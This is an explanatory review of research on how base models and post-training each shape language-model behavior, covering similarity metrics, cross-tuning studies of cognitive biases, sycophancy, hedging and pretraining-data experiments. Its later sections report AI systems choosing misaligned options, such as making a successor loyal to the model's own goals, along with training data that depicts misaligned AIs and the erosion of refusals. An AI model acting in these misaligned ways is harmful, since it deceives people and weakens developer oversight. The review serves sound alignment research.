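For free text, researchers average the embeddings of each model's answers to find its typical answer, then measure the distance between different models' averages. Schaeffer and colleagues do this for 15 models and also report diversity within each model and in the pool. Averages can hide differences, because a model that gives strongly left-wing answers half the time and strongly right-wing answers the other half could have the same average position as a model that always takes the middle.

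Another approach compares mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a test correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so they would match on 68 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa removes that expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the models match on 80 percent of questions, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can also check how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. With four options, two such models would match by chance a third of the time if the three wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. They seldom are, and most models get hard questions wrong, so agreement above chance isn't proof of shared training.

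Researchers use trait profiles to compare models' manner, which has no right answers to score against. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge to compare pairs of responses from different models and pick the one that shows more of a trait, such as friendliness. The trait's strength is kappa, which measures how far a model's win rate is from chance, multiplied by the proportion of pairs in which the judge could choose. Suppose a model appears in 1,000 pairs. The judge finds a difference in friendliness in 600 of them and picks that model in 450. The model wins 75 percent of the decided pairs against an expected 50, so kappa is 0.5 and the strength is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and every value depends on the comparison group, so the same model would score lower against friendlier rivals.

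Researchers can also train a classifier to identify which of several models wrote a text. With four models and equal numbers of texts from each, random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy, so 90 percent would show that the models have recognizable habits. Those habits might be trivial, since the classifier could rely entirely on punctuation. The test prompts also have to differ from the training prompts, or the classifier may learn the prompts' subjects instead of the models' styles.

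A related method describes how the models differ. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how much probability two models assign to each word of existing documents, then groups the words that one model predicts better. In its comparisons, post-trained models were better than base models at predicting dialogue. The method requires access to the models' probabilities, and a model that predicts dialogue well doesn't necessarily write in that style.

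### Dividing the differences between base model and post-training

Cross-tuning produces a grid of models, and analysis of variance divides the differences in the grid among their sources. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two base models on two datasets and scores each of the four results for, say, deference to the user. The scores are invented:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
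| Base A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Base B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The total variation is the sum of the scores' squared distances from the overall average of 0.45, which is 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.17. Each base model's average lies 0.2 from the overall average, so the base model accounts for 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 of the total. Each dataset's average lies 0.05 from it, so the dataset accounts for 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. The base model therefore explains 94 percent of the variation and the dataset 6 percent.

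These shares depend on which bases are chosen. If base B were replaced with a close relative of A that scores 0.25 and 0.35, switching datasets would still change every score by 0.1, but the base would explain only 20 percent of the variance and the dataset 80 percent. It therefore matters whether the chosen bases and datasets vary as much as those that real developers use.

Post-training can also affect different bases in different ways. If base B scored 0.7 after post-training on dataset 1 and 0.6 after dataset 2, both datasets would average 0.45 and the dataset's share of the variance would be zero, even though switching datasets changed each base's score by 0.1. The remaining 6 percent would appear as an interaction between base and dataset. Researchers need more than one training run for each combination of base and dataset to separate this interaction from random differences between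 runs.

Variance shares also leave out whatever all the post-trained models have in common. Suppose base A had scored 0.1 and base B 0.5 before fine-tuning, which would mean that dataset 1 raised both scores by 0.1 and dataset 2 raised both by 0.2. The grid would look the same, and the dataset's share would still be 6 percent, although fine-tuning had doubled base A's score on one dataset and tripled it on the other. Post-training can therefore have a large effect even when the share for post-training data is small. To measure that effect, researchers also have to score the base models, and some studies do so by tracking how far a model's stances drift during training. Other studies use clustering indices instead of variance shares to test whether models group more tightly by base or by dataset.

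### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

A similarity of 0.75 between two models' answers is hard to interpret without a baseline, because answers to the same prompt share a subject, a language and usually a length, all of which raise their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues show this in their critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper which reported that different models give strikingly similar answers. Responses to unrelated prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11, but responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.75 looks like near-duplication compared with 0.11, but it could easily come from two different ideas.

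The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that two models differ, a researcher can first compare two batches of answers from the same model, since random sampling alone makes those differ a little. For a claim that post-training made two models more alike, the natural baseline is the similarity of their base models on the same task, although base models may need a few example answers in the prompt to respond at all. A claim that AI answers are narrower than human ones requires human answers for comparison, because two models that both complete "as busy as a" with "bee" may only be doing what most people would do.

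Good human baselines are getting harder to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to answer three prompts, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Where embeddings and AI judges mislead

Results can change with the embedding model. In tests by Su and colleagues, mean pairwise distance detected the number of topics and how evenly sentences covered them poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another. An embedding model built to capture style failed to detect differences in meaning at all. The reverse problem matters more for comparing assistants, because embeddings built for meaning may largely ignore warmth or bluntness, in which case two assistants with very different manners will seem nearly identical.

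Embedding measures can also register variety that a reader wouldn't notice. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then asked again, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose by 66 percent within models. When an AI labeled the idea behind each metaphor, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change small enough to be due to chance. However, the AI couldn't classify 20 percent of the ordinary responses and about twice as many of the responses to the poet prompt.

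AI judges avoid some of the faults of embeddings because they can assess tone or look for a particular idea. But Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that judges prefer text resembling their own output, and that ratings change with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. This is a problem for comparing assistants, some of which learned from the same models that now serve as judges.

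Even with reliable labels, measured diversity depends on the rules for counting. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 percent of the responses used a river. The effective number of images was 6.23 when the count included 132 responses that offered several metaphors, and 1.86 among the 617 responses that gave only one.

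## Experiments that swap base models and fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, coined the term cross-tuning and used the method to look for the source of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people. Some researchers had already found such biases in base models, which suggested that they came from pretraining, but a 2024 study by Itzhak and other colleagues found that training models to follow instructions often strengthened them.

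### A two-by-two experiment

Itzhak and colleagues took two base models, OLMo-7B (a predecessor of Olmo 3) and Google's T5-11B, and the dataset each developer had used for fine-tuning. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists largely of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, contains single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which gave them 12 models.

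They chose this pair because the developers' own fine-tuned versions erred in opposite directions on some tests. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. On logically valid arguments, Google's fine-tuned T5 (Flan-T5) scored 0.50 and the Allen Institute's fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32. If the data caused this difference, training OLMo on Flan should raise its score, and training T5 on Tulu-2 should lower T5's score.

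Each bias score compares answers to two versions of a question. In a test of anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on an estimate, the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what share of the testing equipment to give to a new testing protocol. The control version simply asks for a percentage. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The score is

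bias score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (the larger of the two answers),

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score stand for the error people typically make. A model that answers 50 percent without the anchor and 70 percent with it scores −1 × (50 − 70)/70, or about 0.29. Itzhak and colleagues average the scores over 200 scenarios with five variations each, and treat averages between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. Thirty biases use this format. For belief bias and the certainty effect (a preference for sure outcomes over better but uncertain ones), the score is the difference in how often the model picks a particular option.

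A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, and models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. A finer version of the vector keeps the 200 scenario averages for each of the 30 biases, for a total of 6,000 numbers.

### How the models group

To test whether the models group by base or by dataset, Itzhak and colleagues used clustering indices, mainly the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

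silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

averaged over all the models. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means the labels say almost nothing about which models are alike. The table also includes a replication on models that other groups had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

| Models and scores | Grouped by base model | Grouped by dataset | Grouped at random |
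|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2 and Mistral, one score per scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base separates them better than grouping by dataset in every comparison, including on two other indices. With one score per bias, the Calinski-Harabasz index, the ratio of the spread between groups to the spread inside them, is 2.75 for base models and 1.65 for datasets. The Davies-Bouldin index, where lower means better separated, is 2.04 for base models and 2.65 for datasets. Itzhak and colleagues also shuffled the labels 100 times to see how often chance did as well. Grouping by base passed this test both with one score per bias and with scenario scores, while grouping by dataset passed only with scenario scores. When an algorithm used the scenario scores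 to sort the models into two groups without any labels, the groups matched the two base models with two exceptions.

The silhouette scores are all close to zero, which is too weak to justify Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining mainly shapes these biases. The base has a larger effect than the dataset, but neither effect is large. With one score per bias, models with the same base lay about 11 percent closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same dataset about 4 percent closer.

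In an analysis of variance on the published scores for the 12 models across all 32 biases, the base model accounts for about 20 percent of the variation, the dataset for 13 percent, the interaction between them for 11 percent and the random seed for 56 percent. With so few models, a factor with no effect would still receive about 9 percent by chance. These results suggest that the base model matters somewhat more than the dataset, and that the random seed matters more than either.

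Averaging over 32 biases also hides the fact that different biases behave differently. These are the average scores over three seeds for some of the clearest cases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The framing effect, in which "90 percent survival" sounds better than "10 percent mortality", varied with the base model. All six OLMo models scored higher than all six T5 models. Loss aversion varied with the fine-tuning data, with all six Tulu-2 models scoring higher than all six Flan models. In-group bias showed neither pattern. Belief bias on valid arguments, one of the tests that had motivated the choice of models, also varied with the base model. Every OLMo model scored below zero, and every T5 model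 scored above zero.

### What a random seed changes

In this kind of fine-tuning, the seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights that training adds. Neither depends on the content of the data, but changing the seed could change the results greatly. Three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Three T5 models trained on Flan with different seeds scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on in-group bias. A researcher who trained only one model of each kind could easily have attributed an effect of the seed to the dataset.

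Overall accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, differed by at most two percentage points between seeds. Scores in individual areas of MMLU varied more, though slightly less than the bias scores. Five biases (status quo, negativity, in-group, endowment and information bias) account for about 60 percent of the variation in bias scores between seeds.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different task. Retraining with new seeds changed the results by about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Itzhak and colleagues average over three seeds to deal with this, but three is a small number. The averages correlated at only 0.49 with the developers' original model for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

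The random seed used in pretraining can also make models differ. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can tell apart models pretrained on the same text with different seeds, although the differences were subtle and shrank when pretraining grew from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues trained 150 small models. They attributed 49 percent of the variation in how often the models refused harmful requests to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the particular pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed, with wide margins of error. Every model had the same post-training recipe, so these shares don't show how much a different recipe would matter. But the results suggest that some of what Itzhak and colleagues call the effect of pretraining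 may be the effect of one particular run, because their study had only one run of each base model.

### Why the base may get too much credit

OLMo and T5 are very different base models, with different architectures, pretraining data and training tasks. OLMo predicts the next token, like the models behind current assistants. T5 has one component that reads the input and another that writes the output, and Google pretrained it to fill in gaps in text. If T5 models resemble one another, any of these differences could be the cause, and the experiment can't separate them. The models also differ in size, though this probably matters less. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found, across 45 models, that larger ones were less prone to cognitive biases, but the gains it highlights are for models above 32 billion parameters.

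The Llama-2 and Mistral replication is the more relevant result for assistants whose base models are similar. Both are 7-billion-parameter models that predict the next token, and the groups that fine-tuned them on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT (a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT) adjusted all the weights. Models with the same base were about 10 percent closer together, and models with the same dataset were about 1 percent closer. But the replication had only six models, which can be divided into two groups of three in just ten ways, so any given division would rank first by chance one time in ten.

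The main experiment probably also understates the effect of the fine-tuning data, because Itzhak and colleagues had to scale down the training. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They checked that their models made at least 85 percent of the original models' gains on MMLU, but the biases did not carry over as well. Flan-T5 scored 0.90 on in-group bias, 0.86 on status quo bias and 0.50 on belief bias, while the T5 models given the scaled-down Flan training averaged 0.19, 0.19 and 0.10.

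It is unclear how much of that is due to LoRA. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tulu-2, compared full fine-tuning with a compressed form of LoRA on Llama-2-7B. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the win rate was 73.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 56.1 percent with compressed LoRA, so the compressed method did worse on the kind of output in which users would notice an assistant's manner. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, found much smaller differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning, with LoRA slightly ahead on open-ended question answering.

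The two datasets may also overlap. Tulu-2 combines material from several sources, and any examples it shares with Flan or ShareGPT would make the conditions more alike and reduce the measured effect of the data.

A further difficulty concerns the phrase "planted in pretraining". On the belief-bias tests the base models themselves showed almost nothing:

| Belief bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
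|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

These are the developers' fully fine-tuned versions. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning then reveals. That fits the results for valid arguments, where the direction depends on the base model, but they assume the latent bias without measuring it. For invalid arguments, fine-tuning raised both scores from about zero to high values. Clustering indices, like variance shares, don't reflect a change common to all the fine-tuned models.

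The experiment also measured cognitive biases rather than tone or values. Neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was designed to give a model a distinctive personality, and the experiment used only supervised fine-tuning. A company that spends months on a model's character and then applies preference optimization changes the model far more than switching between these two datasets does.

### Larger grids and other behaviors

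Harada and colleagues tested a much larger grid, combining ten base models with ten fine-tuning datasets that covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. They recorded the probability each fine-tuned model assigned to the text of 1,950 test questions, then mapped the models so that those with similar probabilities lie close together. The models clustered almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by dataset.

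This supports Itzhak and colleagues' finding with five times as many bases, but most of the models were fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, and those fine-tuned on 20,000 tended to sit further from the center of the map. The probabilities a model gives to exam questions probably also depend mostly on its knowledge and its sense of the language, which presumably come from pretraining. The map doesn't show whether two models would answer a user the same way, and because it is a visual arrangement, it doesn't give the share of variance due to each factor. The same study's test scores suggest that base and dataset interact, since some bases improved with nearly every dataset and others hardly improved at all.

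Sycophancy, the habit of giving way to the user, is closer to what people notice in an assistant. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it at 741 points in the training of 30 models. Their test begins with a short moral account, such as one about someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, then have the user disagree, and record how much more often the model abandons the verdict than after a neutral remark. They measure separately how much a model yields, averaged over 240 accounts, and which accounts it yields on.

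How much a model tends to give way was mostly set before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the tendency rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix, and the typical change from base to finished model was 0.11, in either direction. Which accounts a model yielded on depended more on its post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint after preference optimization to predict which accounts the finished model would yield on removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while using a model post-trained from the same base by another route removed 19 percent. Two assistants can therefore inherit a similar tendency to give way but do so on different questions.

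The cross-tuning results weakly suggest the same split. When Itzhak and colleagues moved from 32 averages to 6,000 scenario scores, grouping by base model weakened and grouping by dataset strengthened slightly, though noisier scores could also explain the weakening. Huang and Cai's evidence comes from following each model's history, because they did not swap datasets between base models.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found a bigger role for post-training. It tested seven kinds of irrelevant prompt cue that can pull a model toward an answer, and base models almost never followed them. The direction in the activations that corresponds to these biases already existed weakly in the base models, and post-training amplified it three- to fivefold. The cue with the clearest trace in base models was an answer suggested by the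 user. That cue is also the closest of the seven to Huang and Cai's test, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Political leanings seem to develop in a similar way. In three model families that *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) examined, the partisan slant appeared only with instruction tuning.

For hedging, the habit of softening claims, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a result that conflicts with Itzhak and colleagues'. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, they had pairs of models reply in turn to forum posts. Four of the models came from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. After a first reply from Meta's Instruct model, 40 percent of second replies hedged when the same model wrote them, compared with 28 and 29 percent for two Tülu 3 versions and 20 percent for a model that DeepSeek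 had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

The study's headline figure compares how often the DeepSeek model hedged when replying to a copy of itself (34 percent) and to a Tülu model (16 percent). This 18-point gap exceeds any hedging gap between models from different families in a matched group of four. It shows that hedging depends on the conversation partner, but not quite that recipes separate models more than bases do. When the models replied directly to the original post, the gap between recipes reached 76.5 points if hedges were counted anywhere in the reply, but only 19.5 points if they were counted in the final paragraph alone, while the gap between families reached 23.4 points. The software detected hedging from a list of 18 cues, and its labels matched an AI judge's only moderately on the Llama models (a kappa of 0.38). The study also lacks a crossed design, so it cannot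 separate the effects of base and post-training, which both differ between models from different families.

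## Experiments that change the pretraining data and keep post-training fixed

Itzhak and colleagues could not separate the effect of pretraining text from that of architecture and training method. Researchers can avoid this problem by pretraining several copies of one model and varying only one part of the data between them. Pretraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models and a single pretraining run per condition.

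### Removing and adding text about AI

The web contains many stories, essays and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this material might learn to expect such behavior from AIs, and then behave that way itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers would reject.

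To test the idea, the researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The four main models differed in how much text about AI they received:

- The unfiltered model received the text as it was.
- The filtered model received no documents with terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or with a word like "robot" alongside one like "kills". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with other documents from the same collection.
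- The bad-example model received the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which an AI makes a misaligned choice.
- The good-example model received the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which an AI faces similar decisions and chooses well.

The test has 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind that put an AI in a similar situation. Most were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and similar formats rather than stories. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents.

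This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns cover only the article and podcast questions and differ in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. One prompt described the model only as an AI assistant, and the other described it as "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
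|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 9% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the unfiltered base model was not far from guessing. Adding bad examples made it choose that option only six points more often on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions, but those questions pose the same kind of dilemma as the article questions and were written by the same model.

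The researchers also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a benevolent AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the targeted documents. The targeted documents may therefore have taught the models how an AI should answer this kind of question more than they improved the models' character.

The personality results support that reading. On a multiple-choice test of the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, the base models barely differed. They differed more on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of that difference. So the data change that cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent had little effect on the traits users would most easily notice.

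### What identical post-training left

Each model then received SFT and DPO based on the Olmo 3 recipe. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time and the good-example model 9 percent, so most of the gap remained after this post-training.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that pretraining has lasting effects, because the post-training hardly addressed the tested behavior. Its safety examples mostly concern users who ask for something dangerous or toxic, whereas the test is about AIs that deceive people or seek power. With the plain prompt, which is closest to the wording used for the base models, post-training changed the results of the unfiltered, filtered and good-example models by at most four points. Training directly against misaligned choices might have closed much of the gap.

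The bad-example model is the exception. Its rate fell from 51 percent to 27 percent with the plain prompt and 21 percent with the other, so it ended up misbehaving less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They took this explanation from earlier work and did not test it. It would not explain why the model's rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, when the data still contained the same proportion of bad examples. The researchers could not explain that drop.

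The exception also depends on timing. Models that received the bad examples only near the end of base training chose the misaligned option 42 to 43 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The same kind of document can therefore make a finished assistant more or less misaligned. The researchers trained one model per condition, so part of this pattern may be chance.

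Further training can also outweigh differences in pretraining data. When the researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix consistently offered more protection than the others. Harmless further training on quiz questions and Python code left misalignment rates about the same, with no sign of elasticity, the tendency of models to revert to their pretraining behavior.

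### Early or late in pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* also concludes that the last 10 percent of base training is enough to get most of the benefit. To test this, the researchers gave some models good examples only during midtraining and others only in an extra stage of one billion tokens after it. Both groups saw about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that received good examples throughout.

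| When good examples appeared | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra stage only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Late examples changed the base models most, but part of that effect disappeared in post-training. Midtraining alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that came from examples throughout pretraining when the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt was used, and about half with no system prompt. The extra stage produced over 90 percent of the improvement in both cases.

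*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reached a different conclusion about timing. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, judging their content by a written constitution. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with the comments either throughout pretraining or only at the end, and gave all the models the same SFT.

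Only models that saw the comments throughout changed their priorities in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first. They also made fewer risky choices than models that saw the comments only at the end, and the gap grew from about 4 points in a smaller model with less training to 19 points in the larger one. Comments at the end worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

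The two studies may disagree because the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* closely resembled the test questions, while the training in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did not target the dilemmas. Late data may be enough to teach a specific response, while broader values may need longer exposure. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The benefit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also depended on post-training. It shrank when the researchers replaced SFT answers written in the persona's voice with the original answers to the same prompts. So even when every model gets the same post-training, the choice of recipe can preserve or hide a difference in pretraining.

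### Models that match and then diverge

Two models can also behave alike at one point in post-training and respond differently to the next stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for this effect in an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They took a version from 49 billion tokens into pretraining, made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a single source:

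- general web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- discussions of how AI should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of the drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

Every copy then received the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO. The 60,000 preference pairs for DPO came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores from AI models. The researchers repeated the post-training with three random seeds and measured

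refusal lost = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO.

After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2 percent. They were also within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions. DPO then reduced refusals in both, since it rewarded helpfulness and not caution, but the safety-text copy lost fewer:

| Set of harmful requests | Refusal lost, web text | Refusal lost, safety text |
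|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The safety-text copy therefore started slightly lower and finished higher, at about 64 percent compared with 57 percent for the other copy. Testing both copies after SFT would have given no reason to expect this. Still, DPO's effect on each copy was about three to four times as large as the gap between them.

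"Matched" is slightly too strong for the full set of six copies. An analysis of variance on their refusal rates after SFT gives an F of 3.3, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance with 18 results, which is about 3.1. The copies were close but probably not identical. After DPO, F rose to 16.4, so they had clearly moved apart.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Lu and colleagues trained the web-text and safety-text copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reached about 59 percent accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. This training taught neither copy anything about harmful requests, so the loss was a side effect, and its size depended on the last text the copy was trained on.

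The order of the text also mattered when Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first, so the later web text had largely undone the protection.

It is less clear that the protection comes specifically from safety content. Mathematical pages and the other web text gave no protection, and discussions of how AI should behave gave almost none, even though they contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. But the copy trained on synthetic educational text refused about as often after DPO as the safety-text copy, with no statistically significant difference. Lu and colleagues describe the educational text's protection as partial because it was weak on AdvBench. They did not identify a mechanism for the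 protection. DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies by almost the same amount, so the safety-text copy did not simply learn less.

The pattern also appeared in Pythia, another family of open models, where the web-text copy lost 25.3 points and the safety-text copy lost 10.5. Those copies were less well matched beforehand, with refusal rates of 84.3 and 79.6 percent after SFT, so Lu and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence.

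The effect shrank as the extra text became a smaller share of the model's training. When the 500 million tokens were about 1 percent of earlier training, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal on the unadjusted test prompts. At 0.1 percent it preserved 3.0 points, but results varied too much between seeds to rule out zero. At about 0.01 percent it preserved only 0.5 points. Shortening the extra text while starting from the same early model gave similar results, although the effect was still clear at 0.1 percent.

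Lu and colleagues also tested persona, values and sycophancy, and found no reliable differences between the copies. The copies' ranking on sycophancy changed depending on whether the researchers scored the probability of each answer, did so in a chat format, or let the model write a reply. Differences on the persona and value tests had no consistent direction. Even the refusal behavior that the safety text preserved was fairly crude, since the safety-text copy in the main experiment also refused more harmless requests.

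### When post-training points the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how much conflicting post-training data it takes to override a difference from midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They midtrained some models on documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair allocation rules, and others on documents about AIs that maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew.

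When the two motives conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and one trained on profit documents chose the more profitable crew 92 percent of the time. *Model Spec Midtraining* similarly reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can arrive at different values because of their midtraining documents.

The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit, the charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent. In ordinary conversation, the model trained with the replacements still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained without them, so comparing only their conversations would have missed the large difference in behavior.

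The post-training method also matters. In a separate test on a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues mostly ran one seed per condition. They cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to *Alignment Pretraining*, as evidence that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason.

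Anthropic reports a more durable benefit. Documents explaining the intended behavior, combined with fine-tuning toward the same behavior, reduced misaligned actions more than fine-tuning alone at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. In these studies, pretraining differences last best when post-training agrees with them or doesn't address them.

### How much ordinary base models might differ

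All these experiments use a high concentration of the kind of text they test. *Alignment Pretraining* used thousands of documents for each article question, and Lu and colleagues trained one copy only on safety text for 500 million tokens. Base models from developers who draw on the same public web probably differ much less in any one respect.

The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models comes closest to an ordinary difference in data selection. The gap was 14 points for the base models on the article questions and 6 points after post-training with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. Even this comparison probably overstates the effect of normal filtering, because this filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including technical articles on machine learning.

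Midtraining could produce larger differences. In Olmo 3 it makes up just under 2 percent of base training, more than the share at which Lu and colleagues found their clearest effect. But much of the midtraining data is mathematics, which gave no protection in their experiment.

It is also hard to know how larger models would respond. The benefit of early comments grew with scale in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, and Baines and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond to midtraining at any dose they tried. Two-option questions also leave it uncertain whether a model would think of the misaligned action on its own or carry it out, because they only test which of the given answers it favors.

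One comparison suggests that ordinary differences between base models could still have a combined effect. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned option 13 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model, whose post-training followed much of the same recipe. But Olmo 3 7B also had about eleven times as much base training and went through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the base model.

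## Experiments that train one base model in different ways

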